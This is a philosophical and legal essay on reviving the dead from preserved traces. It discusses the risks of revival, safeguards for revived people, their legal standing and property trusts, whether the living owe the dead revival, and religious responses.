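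The sum doesn't help someone who thinks endless torment is infinitely bad, because any chance of it, however small, would then outweigh every finite benefit. If an endless good life is also infinitely valuable, the calculation subtracts one infinity from another and has no defined result. Martin doesn't want another life even from kind revivers, so he has no benefit to weigh against the risk and good reason to destroy his papers.

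Deletion may not reduce Ruth's chance of being revived to zero, so her choice depends on how much it would change the odds. Suppose it cuts her chance of a good revival from 5% to 1% and her chance of a bad one from 0.1% to 0.05%. She would give up 4 percentage points of the first to avoid 0.05 percentage points of the second, which is worth it only if the harm of a bad revival would be more than 80 times the value of a good one.

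Deleting Ruth's data works best against someone who wants her in particular. It can keep her secrets from a blackmailer and her voice from a company. It can't remove her from her friends' memories, their inboxes or her relatives' DNA. Anyone running a resurrection simulation would also still try to include her, because her neighbours knew her. Turchin adds that deletion is useless against an AI that creates every possible mind, and recommends working towards benevolent AI instead.

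It may also discourage careful revivers, who would decide that Ruth's few remaining traces weren't enough to bring her back. But careless or cruel revivers might still try, and invent the rest. The woman they woke would be less likely to be Ruth, which might reassure Ruth, but that woman could still be exploited or tormented.

She could instead leave her papers with a custodian who would destroy them under conditions she set. *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* discusses a similar opt-out clause for preserved brains. Its examples of such conditions include an imminent hostile AI and a malevolent dictator whose army is about to take over the world. An opt-out clause keeps open the chance of a good revival, but it works only if the custodian is warned in time and nobody has made another copy.

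### Safeguards

The simplest protection is a rule that no revived person owes anything for her revival or for being kept alive. Without the second part, a monthly charge for the computer her mind runs on, with a threat to switch it off, would put her back in debt. The rule would remove the profit from forced labour, but it wouldn't stop a company from selling tickets to see her, so she would also need the right to refuse any work and keep what she earned.

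A limit on copying should apply to every copy that runs, however briefly, since the company could finish using its 1,000 copies of Anna in an afternoon. Revivers may need a stored backup in case of accidents, but someone other than the reviver should hold it. Anna could consent to further copies once she was free to say no. Violations would be hard to detect because the Anna who survives has no way of knowing about the others, so inspectors would need records from the computers.

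An independent guardian could speak for Agnes while she learned how the new world worked. The guardian shouldn't take money from the revivers, and would need to see her alone and be able to move her out of their control. But the revivers could easily fool a guardian who only talked to her, by presenting a contented Agnes while another copy of her worked next door. Guardians can also abuse their power, so Agnes should be able to complain to a court and ask for a different guardian.

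A ban on private revival would stop families from reviving a grandmother for Sunday visits and companies from reviving singers, but it would leave revival to governments, which have the strongest motives for interrogating the dead or using them as propaganda. Licensing revivals and dividing the power over them would be safer. One body would keep the traces, another would carry out the revival and a third would appoint the revived person's guardian. Courts could stop any of the three, though a determined dictator could still take over all of them.

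The ban would also get harder to enforce as revival needed less computing power. While it took a building full of computers, inspectors could find most of the places capable of it. If a home computer were ever enough, a lonely man could rebuild his ex-wife from her old messages and keep her hidden at home, and the police might never know. Laws against private revival would therefore help most early on, and after that Ruth's safety would depend more on who had copies of her letters.

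## What legal and social standing would a revived person have?

If the woman rebuilt from old messages got out of the house and went to the police, they would find a record of her death. No legislature seems to have planned for a case like hers, but many have planned for living people who are recorded as dead. Their cases are the closest the law has come to dealing with revival.

### Living people whom the law called dead

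Donald Miller left his home in Ohio in 1986, owing child support. In 1994 his ex-wife asked a probate court to declare him dead so that their daughters could receive Social Security benefits. He later came back, and in 2013 he asked the same judge to reverse the ruling. The judge said Miller appeared to be in good health but told him "you're still deceased as far as the law is concerned", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Ohio judge tells man he’s still legally dead* (2013). Ohio allows three years to undo such a ruling, and 19 had passed. But the federal government decided that Miller was alive and asked his daughters to return more than $47,000 in benefits, according to Fox News' *US agency wants family of Ohio man declared dead to repay benefits* (2015).

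Constantin Reliu left Romania in 1992 to work as a cook in Turkey and lost touch with his family. His wife had him declared dead, and he found out only in January 2018, after Turkey expelled him over expired papers. In March a court refused to annul his death certificate because he had applied "too late" (Euronews, 2018). Turkey had banned him for life and he couldn't legally work in Romania, so he couldn't earn a living in either country. He also complained that his wife had unlawfully taken over a property. In July he persuaded a second court, in his birthplace, that he was alive. Until then he had depended on his neighbours, according to Arab News' *Staying alive* (2018).

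When Lal Bihari, in India, applied for a business loan at 21, he discovered that he was recorded as dead. Relatives who wanted his share of the family land had got an official to make the entry. He spent 18 years trying to get his name into state records. Outlook India's *In UP's Azamgarh, 'Living Dead' Have A Long Legal Battle To Fight* describes how he kidnapped a cousin for a week, hoping the boy's mother would name him in a complaint, and applied for a widow's pension for his wife. People called him a ghost to his face. An official restored his name in 1994, and he gave the land to his cousins.

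Lal Bihari also founded the Mritak Sangh, or Association of the Dead, to help others in his position. After he took their cases to court, officials in his district checked 90 complaints, confirmed 29 and corrected the land records in those cases, according to the National Human Rights Commission's *Important Intervention*. In 2023 a court refused him compensation and fined him for wasting its time. It reasoned that greedy relatives had caused the problem and that the state had never declared him dead.

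Correcting one register may not be enough. A district official recorded Dhiraji Devi, a retired colliery worker, as alive in the family register, but she was still missing from the land records. A revived person would need a single decision that every office had to follow. They would also need it for their safety. The son-in-law of an elderly woman whom officials had recorded as dead told DW that if someone killed her, it wouldn't make a difference.

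Miller and Reliu lost because they missed deadlines, not because a judge doubted who they were. A woman revived after two centuries would miss all of those deadlines too. But the laws they relied on exist to correct mistaken declarations of death, and Anna, whose brother promised to burn her diary, really did die. Annulling her death certificate would make the record false, so the record should instead give the date of her death and the date on which revivers woke someone with her memories.

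### Original, heir or newcomer

Fingerprints or a relative's DNA could help prove Miller's identity. They would prove little about Anna's, because the revivers could have given the revived woman Anna's DNA. Her knowledge of Anna's diary would also prove little if the revivers had used the diary to reconstruct her. A court could learn more by keeping some of Anna's letters from the revivers and later questioning the woman about them. Correct answers would show that the reconstruction was accurate, but not that the woman was Anna.

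Courts would therefore have to choose a legal status without knowing whether the revived woman is Anna. They could treat her as Anna, as a different person who may inherit what Anna left her, or as a new person with no legal past.

| Issue | Original | Heir | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property already distributed | May ask for it back | Receives only what was set aside for her | No claim |
| Marriage | Might resume | None | None |
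| Old debts | Might still owe them | Pays at most from what she receives | None |
| Citizenship | May keep the old one | Might get it by descent | Depends on where she wakes |
| Children | Still their parent | A relative, at most | No legal tie |
| Crimes of the first life | Could face trial | Not responsible | Not responsible |

**Property.** Under *Chapter 2121* of the Ohio Revised Code, a person who returns within three years can recover property from those who received it, or its value if they have sold it, but buyers keep what they bought. The National People's Congress's *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) likewise entitles a returned person to their property or appropriate compensation. Anna's heirs would have a better defence than Miller's, because she was dead when they inherited. After two hundred years, reopening her estate would also mean taking houses from strangers.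 A woman revived two years after a car crash has a stronger case for getting back what her husband still has, particularly things that matter mostly to her, such as her letters. Her children shouldn't have to repay the benefits they lived on while she was dead.

**Marriage.** In Ohio, a marriage stays dissolved even if the court reverses its ruling that a spouse is presumed dead. England and Wales have the same rule, which protects any later marriage, according to the *Presumption of Death Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013). In Romania, a new marriage stands if the spouse who remarried acted in good faith. China revives the old marriage automatically unless the spouse has married someone else or refuses in writing. For revived people, it would be better to require new consent from both spouses. A widower shouldn't have to file a refusal to avoid being married to a woman who may not be his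 wife, and she might not want to be married to him either. If both want the marriage, they can marry again, whichever theory of identity is true.

**Debts and contracts.** Creditors can usually collect from a dead person's estate, but any debt the estate can't cover goes unpaid. If Anna can't take back her house, it would be unfair to let the lender's successors pursue her for the unpaid part of an old loan. A revived person who does recover property should pay old debts up to its value. Contracts for personal work, such as a singer's engagement, generally end at death, and revivers shouldn't be able to reinstate them.

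**Citizenship.** A country that permits a revival should have to accept the revived person as a citizen, because they might not have citizenship anywhere else. Agnes, the weaver who died in 1380, was a subject of Richard II, but that may not make her a British citizen today. A man who died in Austria-Hungary would find that the country no longer exists. Treating revived people as newcomers might not help, since some countries give citizenship to babies born on their soil but none has said whether revival counts as birth. Without citizenship, revived people could end up like Reliu, with nowhere they were allowed to work.

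A 2026 revision of India's electoral rolls removed 130 million names, including that of Kamta Prasad, a living tailor listed as dead. Officials advised some excluded voters to apply as new voters, according to AsiaOne's *Declared dead* (2026). One woman feared that she could lose her subsidised food if her family's names weren't restored. Shrivastava (2026), in *Voter Listed In Electoral Roll Cannot Be Deleted Without Notice*, quotes a Supreme Court judge's view that officials must give voters notice and a hearing before deleting them, unless they are dead, an exception that makes sense only if the record of death is correct.

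Agnes, who has never voted, might register as a new voter, but large numbers of revived voters could be a problem. If a country with 40 million living voters revived 60 million people who had died before 1850, the revived could vote to take the vote away from women. Making them wait a few years to vote, like the residence period many countries require of immigrants, would give them time to learn about the society they were joining. Excluding them permanently would leave them subject to laws made by people who had no need to listen to them. Copies of a person are a harder case, because if every copy had a vote, anyone with enough computers could win an election.

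**Children.** China's civil code doesn't let a returned parent undo an adoption that took place while the declaration of death was in force. The same rule seems right for a mother who died when her son was four and is revived when he is ten and has adoptive parents. She should be able to ask to see him, and how often she does should depend on his welfare. That would be reasonable even if she is only a new person who remembers being his mother. If the son is seventy when his mother is revived at thirty, he won't need a guardian, but he may end up looking after her.

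**Crimes.** Benjamin Schreiber, serving a life sentence for murder in Iowa, argued that his sentence ended in 2015, when he briefly died in hospital before doctors resuscitated him. In 2019 an appeals court ruled that he was either alive and had to stay in prison, or dead, in which case his appeal was moot. By that reasoning, a murderer revived after a lasting death could still be punished.

To convict a reconstructed man of a murder committed before his revival, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he is the person who committed it, which nobody could do at present. Even a vivid memory of the murder wouldn't be enough, since the revivers might have built it from a newspaper report. Courts should therefore not punish him, though they could restrain him if he was dangerous now. He might still get his old house back, because property disputes usually require only that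 a claim be more likely true than not. Punishing an innocent man is a worse mistake than giving a house to the wrong person, though the victim's family may find the outcome outrageous.

### Trusts for a future self

People who expect to be revived can try to preserve money for themselves through a trust, in which one person or company holds property for another's benefit. Some American lawyers now write revival trusts for people who plan to have their bodies frozen. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024) describes two approaches. Mark House, an Arizona lawyer, treats the revived person as a new legal person and names them as the only beneficiary. Peggy Hoyt, in Florida, treats the revived person as the same person and often has the trust pay relatives or the cryonics company in the meantime. She also makes clients define revival. Some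 insist on having their full memory, while others would accept a clone or an upload.

House's approach amounts to treating the revived person as an heir. This avoids having to reverse a death certificate and would work even if the reconstructed person isn't the original.

The main legal limit on a revival trust is the rule against perpetuities, which restricts how long a trust can last so that rich families can't tie up property for generations. Many American states set the limit at 90 to 100 years, but Arizona allows 500 and Florida 1,000. A trust also normally has a beneficiary who can take the trustee to court, but Greenleaf Trust, a trust company, points out that a revival trust may have none until the person wakes. Greenleaf applies the idea of a revival trust to people who hope to return through "mind files" as well as to people who are frozen, so someone who left only traces could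 set one up too.

House gives a trust protector, an outsider who can also change the trust's terms, the power to decide whether revival has happened. A protector who works for the company that does the reviving could declare a chatbot to be the client and release the money. Someone also has to decide when to give up on revival. Victoria Haneman, who proposed the right to be dead, says the trust should name who gets the money if revival proves impossible.

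Steve LeBel, a retired hospital executive in Michigan, plans to put $100,000 in his revival trust. If that grew by 3% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $37 million in 200 years. If fees and taxes reduced the growth to 1%, it would be worth about $730,000. House asks clients for at least $500,000 so that fees don't use the money up.

### Two women, one estate

Suppose Clara dies in 2030 and leaves a trust for "my revived self", which holds $900,000 by 2230. That year a team in Lisbon rebuilds her from letters. A few months later a team in Osaka also rebuilds her, from recordings. Both women remember signing the trust, and each believes the money is hers.

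Two women revived from Clara's traces, one in Lisbon and one in Osaka, can't both be Clara in the strict sense. If each were the same person as Clara, they would be the same person as each other, yet one can be asleep while the other eats lunch. A judge who has to find the original must therefore reject at least one of them. Giving everything to the woman who woke first would reward a hasty revival. The judge could test both on 100 facts from sealed letters, but if one gets 83 right and the other 86, the difference could easily be luck.

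If the law treats the two revived women as Clara's heirs, the judge can give each of them $450,000 without deciding which one is Clara. Both could keep her name, with separate identity numbers so that neither is billed for the other's taxes. If Clara's husband had also been revived, either woman could ask him to marry her, but he could refuse them both.

However, equal shares could encourage fraud. If the Osaka company ran eight more copies of its Clara, ten claimants would receive $90,000 each, and the company would control nine of those shares, worth $810,000. A better trust would pay one share to each independent reconstruction and accept no claims after a fixed date. The extra copies would have done nothing wrong, so the company that made them should have to support them from its own funds.

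### Would a digital person be a person in law?

All of this assumes that the woman can own property, marry and sue. If she has a human body, courts would probably treat her as a human being, although China's civil code gives people civil rights only from birth until death, and she has already died. If she runs on a computer, courts might treat her as software belonging to whoever owns the machine, in which case she would have no standing to complain of forced labour.

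A legal person doesn't have to be conscious. Companies are legal persons, which means they can own property and go to court. Lawmakers could give a digital Anna the same powers without first settling whether she has experiences. But a company's owners may dissolve it whenever they like, so she would also need protections that companies lack.

Some American states have moved the other way. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. These laws also cover things such as animals or bodies of water, and they weren't written with revived humans in mind. Anna's lawyer could argue that a mind modelled on a woman who lived isn't artificial intelligence. That argument would be harder to make under a bill that Ohio legislators introduced in 2025,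 which defines AI broadly enough to include software that simulates human-like thinking. The bill declares all AI nonsentient and would stop it from marrying or owning property, so Clara's trust would have nobody to pay.

The dispute behind these laws is about today's AI systems. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that some AI systems might realistically be conscious in the near future, and that companies should prepare for this. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that making machines legal persons could let the people behind them escape liability by blaming something that can't be made to pay. Their objection also applies here to some extent, because a reviver could have Anna sign its riskiest contracts. Lawmakers could prevent that by keeping the reviver liable for anything it made her do.

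If functionalists are wrong about consciousness, a digital Anna may be only an elaborate imitation, and giving her Clara's kind of trust would hand the money to whoever controlled the program. But lawmakers don't have to grant every right at once. Children, for example, have rights long before they can vote or sign most contracts. A ban on deleting or tormenting a digital Anna would do other people little harm if she turned out to feel nothing, so it could come before any right to property or a vote.

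## Do the living owe it to the dead to bring them back?

Suppose the revivers had chosen not to wake Agnes and Anna, even though they could have revived both women and treated them well. They would have wronged the women only if they had a duty to revive them, and a good reason to do something isn't always a duty. Someone who refuses to give a kidney to a stranger passes up a chance to do great good, whereas a man who refuses to repay a loan wrongs the lender.

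A duty to the dead would also depend on revival bringing back the original person. If revival would only create a new woman with Agnes's memories, Agnes would gain nothing, and if it never happened, no new woman would exist to be wronged. The philosopher Lukas Meyer explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* that merely possible people have no right to come into existence.

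### Fedorov's common task

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), who worked as a librarian in Moscow, thought that parents use up their strength bearing and raising their children, then die and leave them the world. He concluded that children owe their parents life, and can return it in full only by bringing them back. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, describe resurrection in his work as "the collective duty of the living to the dead".

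Fedorov wanted people to work at raising the dead rather than wait for God to do it. Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov distinguished *voskresenie*, the resurrection that believers hope for, from *voskreshenie*, the act of raising the dead, which God would accomplish through human work. In *Вопрос о братстве, или родстве* ("The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship"), Fedorov proposes turning the dogma of resurrection into a commandment. He thought a duty to their fathers could unite believers with doubters and the educated with the uneducated, whereas people can argue endlessly about a dogma.

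The task would reorganise all of society. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection* quotes his demand that people replace armaments with "life-giving tools" and fight "the blind force of nature" instead of each other. Everyone would have a duty to work, which would make a right to work unnecessary.

It is doubtful that life is a debt. Parents choose to have children, the children can't refuse, and a benefit that nobody asked for creates a weaker obligation than a loan does. The argument is stronger for a woman who died in childbirth, because she died giving her child life, though the child still had no choice about it. Even if life is a debt, the lender can cancel it. Martin wrote that he had had his life, so even a very grateful son wouldn't repay him by waking him.

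The debt also seems to leave out everyone who had no descendants, including the many children who died young. Fedorov answers that everyone should see himself as "a son of all the deceased fathers", in a passage from the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Nikolay Fyodorov*. Arithmetic partly supports him. Someone born around 2000 has two parents and four grandparents, and 25 generations back their family tree has more than 33 million places. England had only about two and a half million people in Agnes's time, so the same people must fill many of those places, and people with English ancestry today share a great many ancestors. It would make sense for them to repay such a debt together. But the debt would still leave out Agnes's daughter if she died at three, since she is nobody's ancestor.

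Fedorov also thought that people would stop fighting once they saw it as "possible, and therefore obligatory" to put the energy they waste on war into universal salvation. The phrase comes from the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Nikolai Fedorov (1829-1903)*. Many possible things aren't obligatory, so he also needs to show that raising the dead is a better use of the effort than the alternatives. Raising the dead is easily better than war, but showing that it is better than running hospitals is much harder.

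### Does the date of death matter?

The argument from rescue applies regardless of what the dead did for anyone. The essay *Resurrecting all humans ever lived as a technical problem*, which compared a girl who died in 1930 with one in intensive care, calls resurrection "ethically equal to saving a human in grave danger", and rescuing people is often a duty. In the philosopher Peter Singer's best-known example, a passer-by can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond but will get his clothes muddy. Nearly everyone agrees that he must save the child. If the date of death makes no difference, revivers who could bring back the girl from 1930 as easily as he could save the child must do so too.

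The essay supports its claim about dates with the example of a broken teleporter. The machine records every detail of a woman's body, destroys the body, and jams before building a new one. An engineer can finish the job by pressing a button. Anyone who thinks people survive teleporters should think that he must press it. If he found the record ten years later, he should still press the button.

But if most of the record is gone and the engineer would have to make up the rest, he no longer has a clear duty, because he probably can't save her. The same is true of the girl from 1930, who left only a few bones.

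Whether the living have this duty also depends on the cost. Singer's passer-by has to ruin his clothes, but few people think he would have to give up everything he owned. At $2 million each, the invented price of Agnes's revival, bringing back the 109 billion dead in PRB's estimate would cost about $218,000 trillion, or around 1,800 years of the world's economic output at roughly $120 trillion a year. A duty to rescue everybody is hard to believe at that price. It is quite plausible at $100 each, when the total would be about a month's output.

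The essay accepts that even a very rich society might have better uses for its resources, such as preventing the universe from running down, and proposes dealing with more pressing problems before resurrecting people. That order is sensible because Agnes can wait as long as her traces survive, whereas a drowning child can't. For the same reason, the girl from 1930 doesn't have quite the same claim as the girl in intensive care, whom doctors must treat immediately.

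### Parents, and their parents

Turchin tries to argue from reviving one dead person to reviving all of them. He notes that societies care for terminally ill people even though paying surrogate mothers to have healthy babies would be cheaper. He thinks this is partly because people have strong bonds with particular parents, spouses, children and friends. He then combines those bonds with Fedorov's debt in an argument by induction, which means showing that something holds for one case and that each case leads to the next.

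1. Someone alive has an obligation to revive a dead parent.
2. The parent, once revived, has the same obligation to her own parents.
3. Repeating this step brings back everyone who has ever lived and, Turchin suggests, maybe even animals.

The argument fails if Fedorov's debt isn't a real obligation. Even if it is, the revived parent's obligation belongs to her, and she has no means of carrying it out. Her revivers don't take it on, just as a surgeon who saves a man's life doesn't take on his debts. The revivers owe Agnes a good deal for waking her without asking, perhaps including help in finding people she misses, but they aren't obliged to revive everyone those people miss in turn.

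Turchin could rely on what revived people want instead of what they owe. If 90% of people would want their parents back, the chance that every generation in a single line of 25 would want the previous one back is only about 7%. But most people are connected to others in several ways. If Agnes's son doesn't want her back, her sister might, and Agnes would want the daughter who died at three, whom Fedorov's debt left out. Reviving people because others want them back could therefore reach nearly everybody who ever had a family or a friend.

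Wishes usually give other people a reason to help, but only sometimes a duty. That reason arises only once someone has been revived and has the wish, so if nobody is revived, nobody is left lonely. If revivers know that the traces of a woman's children are gone, her likely grief is a reason not to begin with her.

### Justice for people who died terribly

Some people's deaths were unjust. In 1937 the German critic Walter Benjamin and the philosopher Max Horkheimer, both in exile from the Nazis, disagreed about whether anyone could still help the victims of past injustice. Benjamin wanted historians to treat the past as unfinished. Horkheimer wrote back that "the slain are really slain", and that anyone who seriously denied it would have to believe in the Last Judgment.

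*Solidarity with the Past and the Work of Translation* (Pensky, 2012) quotes Benjamin's response that history is a form of remembrance as well as a science, and that remembrance can turn completed suffering "into something incomplete". Benjamin admitted that this was theology. On Pensky's reading, the dispute is about whether the significance of the victims' deaths is final, and only an agent outside ordinary history, such as God, could change it.

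Revival would let people inside history change part of it. A girl murdered at ten went through terror and lost perhaps sixty years of life. Revival could give her those years, and Horkheimer's sentence would then no longer be true of her, but she would still have gone through the terror. Habermas (2001), in *Faith and knowledge*, describes people's wish that the suffering they caused had never happened, and says that the lost hope of resurrection "leaves behind a perceptible vacuum". Revival might fill some of that vacuum, but it couldn't undo the suffering.

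The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux argues that the living can't properly mourn people who died terrible deaths without hoping for their return. His 2006 essay "Spectral Dilemma", published in English in Urbanomic's *Collapse IV* (2008), calls these dead spectres. They include children, and parents who died knowing that their children would die in the same way. A religious believer says that life is unbearable unless the spectres get "another chance to live". An atheist replies that any God who could have saved them let them die, and that eternity under such a God would be hell. Meillassoux agrees with the believer that the dead need another life, and with the atheist that it can't come from a God who let them die.

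Meillassoux's solution is that God doesn't exist but might one day. David Hume showed that neither logic nor experience can prove that the laws of nature will still hold tomorrow. Meillassoux concludes that they could really change for no reason at all, and that a god not responsible for past disasters could then appear and give the dead new lives. A reply in French, *Si la contingence est absolue, le désespoir aussi* ("If contingency is absolute, so is despair"), argues that nobody who accepts this can reasonably believe in the god to come. That seems right, because if anything can happen for no reason, a god who torments the dead is as possible as one who restores them.

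A benevolent superintelligence might meet Meillassoux's requirements better than his god does, since it could offer the spectres another life and wouldn't have existed when they died. He rejects the hope that future people will master death by technology, because it depends on a law of nature that nobody can show exists. That objection would no longer hold if somebody built the technology. But his essay still wouldn't establish a duty to use it, because it is mainly about what the living need in order to mourn.

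A duty is easier to find when the wrongdoer still exists. Britain hanged Timothy Evans in 1950 for the murder of his baby daughter. His neighbour John Christie, later found to be a serial killer, had probably killed her. The government pardoned Evans in 1966 and eventually compensated relatives. If the British state could give Evans back the life it took, and he would want it, paying his relatives wouldn't settle what it owed him. This is a stronger case for a duty than anything in Fedorov, but it covers far fewer people than Meillassoux's essay does. It doesn't cover a child who died terribly of plague in 1350, for example, because no state or person was responsible for the death.

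Old debts can lapse. Meyer's encyclopedia entry discusses an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in which one group wrongly uses another's waterhole until an ecological disaster gives the intruders a right to share it. In a famine, Britain could likewise put feeding the living ahead of reviving Evans. Waldron also thinks a claim to land can weaken because the people who lost it have come to live without it, but Evans hasn't built another life, so his claim wouldn't weaken in that way.

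### Who holds the claim?

It isn't obvious that Evans, being dead, can hold a claim against anyone. On the will theory of rights, people have a right only if they can enforce or waive it, which excludes the dead. On the interest theory, a right protects someone's interests even if they can't act on it. Infants can therefore have rights, but Evans can have them only if his interests can still matter after his death, which sceptics about posthumous harm deny. De Baets (2023), in *The posthumous dignity of dead persons*, treats the inability of the dead to defend themselves as a kind of vulnerability. This gives the living a reason to be careful if there is still somebody to protect.

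Meyer's idea of surviving duties avoids the dispute. Some of living people's rights impose duties on others in the future. When the person dies, the right ends, but the duty can continue because the reasons for it still apply. Some of those reasons matter to everyone, such as being able to trust others to keep their promises and protect the reputations people deserve. A living person or institution has to carry out the duty, but it doesn't depend on the dead still having rights.

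This supports revival in only a few cases. Agnes had no right in 1380 to be revived, so there was no duty to revive her that could outlast her. If Ruth's daughter promises to have Ruth revived if that becomes possible, the daughter has a duty to try, but she may die before then, and her own children have promised nothing. The British state violated Evans's right to life, and its duty to make amends could outlast him. Meyer has proposed symbolic compensation for dead victims, such as public memorials, because the living can't compensate them in any other way, but revival would give the living another way.

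Franchitti bases such duties on relationships. Friends and partners commit themselves to each other's interests and don't expect that commitment to end at death. A widow whose husband badly wanted to live again might therefore have a strong reason to help bring him back. Nobody now alive knew Agnes, but if the revivers woke her husband first, he could have a commitment to her. Turchin's chain might therefore create duties for revived people even if it creates none for the revivers.

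Some philosophers think that supposed duties to the dead are really duties to the living, such as grieving relatives or a public that relies on promises. Suppose Ruth's daughter pays a company to revive Ruth, and the company delivers an unconscious imitation so convincing that nobody ever finds out. The daughter is happy and public trust is intact, yet the company seems to have failed Ruth as well as deceived her daughter. A sceptic about duties to the dead can reply that the deception explains everything wrong here. But if the daughter had knowingly ordered an imitation, she would have deceived nobody and still broken her promise to her mother.

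### Is remembrance enough?

After 1945, arguments about what a country owes the dead were mostly about memory. Pensky describes how Habermas opposed conservative historians in the 1980s who wanted West Germany to recover a more ordinary national pride. Habermas thought the country's victims limited what it was free to forget. Christian Lenhardt, whom Pensky also discusses, argued that a generation that finally lives in justice owes a debt to the people who suffered before it. This resembles Fedorov's picture of children living at their parents' expense, but Lenhardt's generation meets that debt through rituals of thanks and remembrance.

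Remembrance was the most that Benjamin could offer the dead in 1937, but it might not be enough if they could be revived. If the police could free a kidnapped woman, nobody would accept a memorial to her as a substitute. Similarly, the state that hanged Evans couldn't reasonably say that a pardon was enough if it could also bring him back to life.

For most of the dead, though, remembrance may be better than anything revivers could do. People who put a murdered woman's name on a memorial record only what they know. Revivers who had only her name would probably create someone else. That would do nothing for the murdered woman, and people might wrongly believe they had fulfilled their duty to her.

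### What could anyone owe before revival is possible?

Nobody in 2026 has a duty to revive the dead, because nobody can, just as a bystander who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. If the information that made Agnes who she was no longer exists anywhere, nobody will ever have a duty to revive her. But the bystander may still have to call for help, and a debtor who can't pay this year shouldn't burn the money he will need next year. The arguments could therefore support some duties already.

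| Argument | If revivers could bring back the original | What it asks for now |
|---|---|---|
| Fedorov's debt | A good reason to revive parents who would want it | Ask living parents what they want |
| Rescue | A duty if it is cheap and reliable and the person would want it; otherwise at most a good reason | Keep good records of people who want to return, if that costs little |
| Turchin's chain | A good reason to continue once some people are back | Nothing until someone plans a revival |
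| Justice for victims | A duty for surviving wrongdoers, if the victim would want to return | Preserve evidence about victims and clear their names |
| Surviving duties | A duty only if someone promised revival or must make amends | Keep promises about people's papers |

None of the arguments shows that everyone has a duty to revive all the dead. When a person's wishes are unknown, as Agnes's are, reviving them may at most be permissible, and only if the case for acting without consent succeeds.

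Even if reviving the dead counts as rescue, it justifies very little public spending at present. Suppose storing a dead woman's letters and recordings costs $50 and raises her chance of returning by 1 in 10,000. That comes to $500,000 for each person who returns. Some charities can save a living child from malaria for roughly $5,000, so storage would have to raise the woman's chance by 1 in 100 to do as well. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but nobody has good grounds for putting it as high as 1 in 100. A family that keeps a box of letters in a cupboard spends almost nothing, so it doesn't have to choose between storing them and saving a child.

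The duty to keep traces can also conflict with a promise. Anna's brother, for example, had promised her that he would burn her diary. Suppose her lover had wanted to live again, and the diary was the only detailed record of him. Burning it would have destroyed the lover's best chance of returning. But the brother had promised the lover nothing and had no good reason to think that anyone could ever use the diary to revive him, so he should have kept his promise to Anna.

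## How do religious traditions judge technological resurrection?

Fedorov thought people should raise the dead themselves instead of waiting for God, and a few religious writers today agree with him. Most religious authorities who have commented disagree, but they were usually answering questions about chatbots and videos that imitate the dead. A religion that forbids a chatbot of a dead father might still allow people to bring him back to life.

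### A command to raise the dead

*How to Raise the Dead* (Cannon, 2019) makes the fullest modern religious case for real revival. Lincoln Cannon helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which is independent of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. He begins with Jesus telling his disciples to "raise the dead". Elijah, Elisha, Peter and Paul do so in the Bible, and Nephi does in the Book of Mormon. Cannon concludes that Christ will raise the dead through human beings, using whatever means God has provided. Brigham Young, the Church's second president, taught that people who had become immortal would resurrect their own friends and relatives, so the idea has more support in Cannon's tradition than in most others.

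Many Christians read the command to raise the dead as an order to the apostles to work miracles. But the same verse in Matthew's gospel tells the apostles to heal the sick, and Christians have built hospitals without thinking that medicine competes with God. Cannon can fairly ask why they should treat raising the dead differently.

Mormons already act on behalf of the dead through proxy baptism, in which a living person is baptised for someone who has died. In *We Should Resurrect the Dead*, Cannon (2009) described a Sunday school lesson that covered the practice, after which he wondered whether it might lead Mormons to work on ageing and then on resurrection. He expected some people to find this blasphemous, and replied that it is blasphemous only "for those who worship death".

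Proxy baptism also shows that a gift to the dead can cause deep offence. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints teaches that the dead may accept or reject a baptism, so on its own view the rite imposes nothing. Many Jews were still appalled that members had baptised victims of the Holocaust, and in 1995 the Church agreed to stop unless the victims were ancestors of living members. Revival would impose far more, because the dead couldn't reject it until someone had already revived them.

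Mormons research their family trees partly to find out whom to baptise, and Cannon's method builds on that work. In "Resurrection by Family History", one historian makes a model of a dead person and others improve it until it is practically indistinguishable from the original. A superintelligent historian might complete the model by tracing present effects back to their causes. But each new version adds only guesses once the evidence runs out.

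Cannon answers six objections, two of them about identity. He argues that a resurrected body needn't be the same body, since living bodies change too, and that a mind needn't be continuous, since people still think they are themselves after a general anaesthetic. For him, resurrection requires only what is "psychosocially sufficient" for a person and their community to recognise who they are. This standard is too easy to meet. Bob, who couldn't remember his friend's surname, would recognise John Simpson as that friend, and Simpson would recognise himself, even if the man who died was John Smith. Anaesthesia also differs from resurrection because the patient keeps the same brain throughout.

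Some of his other answers are better. To the objection that revival would need a computer larger than the universe, he replies that revivers needn't calculate details nobody cares about, such as how many mosquitoes there were in prehistory. He accepts that revivers could make several copies of one person, and would deal with this through laws about identity. He also says nobody knows that Jesus raised the dead without technology, which is true but isn't a reason to think Jesus used it.

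### Does resurrection belong to God?

Israel365 News' *Project December* (2021) collects responses to a chatbot service from several rabbis, some of whom also discussed real revival. Moshe Halperin, from an institute that studies technology under Jewish law, said that some areas are "strictly divine", including reviving the dead. Yosef Berger, rabbi of King David's Tomb in Jerusalem, cited the twelfth-century scholar Maimonides, whose last principle of faith is that the dead will rise when it pleases the Creator. Berger thought that human attempts were forbidden and bound to fail.

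Mark Goldfeder, a rabbi who taught law at Emory University, saw less of a conflict. He said that recreating someone's consciousness would not be the resurrection Judaism traditionally expects, so he couldn't imagine why it would be a problem "if it is done with proper consent". He was the only one of these rabbis to mention consent.

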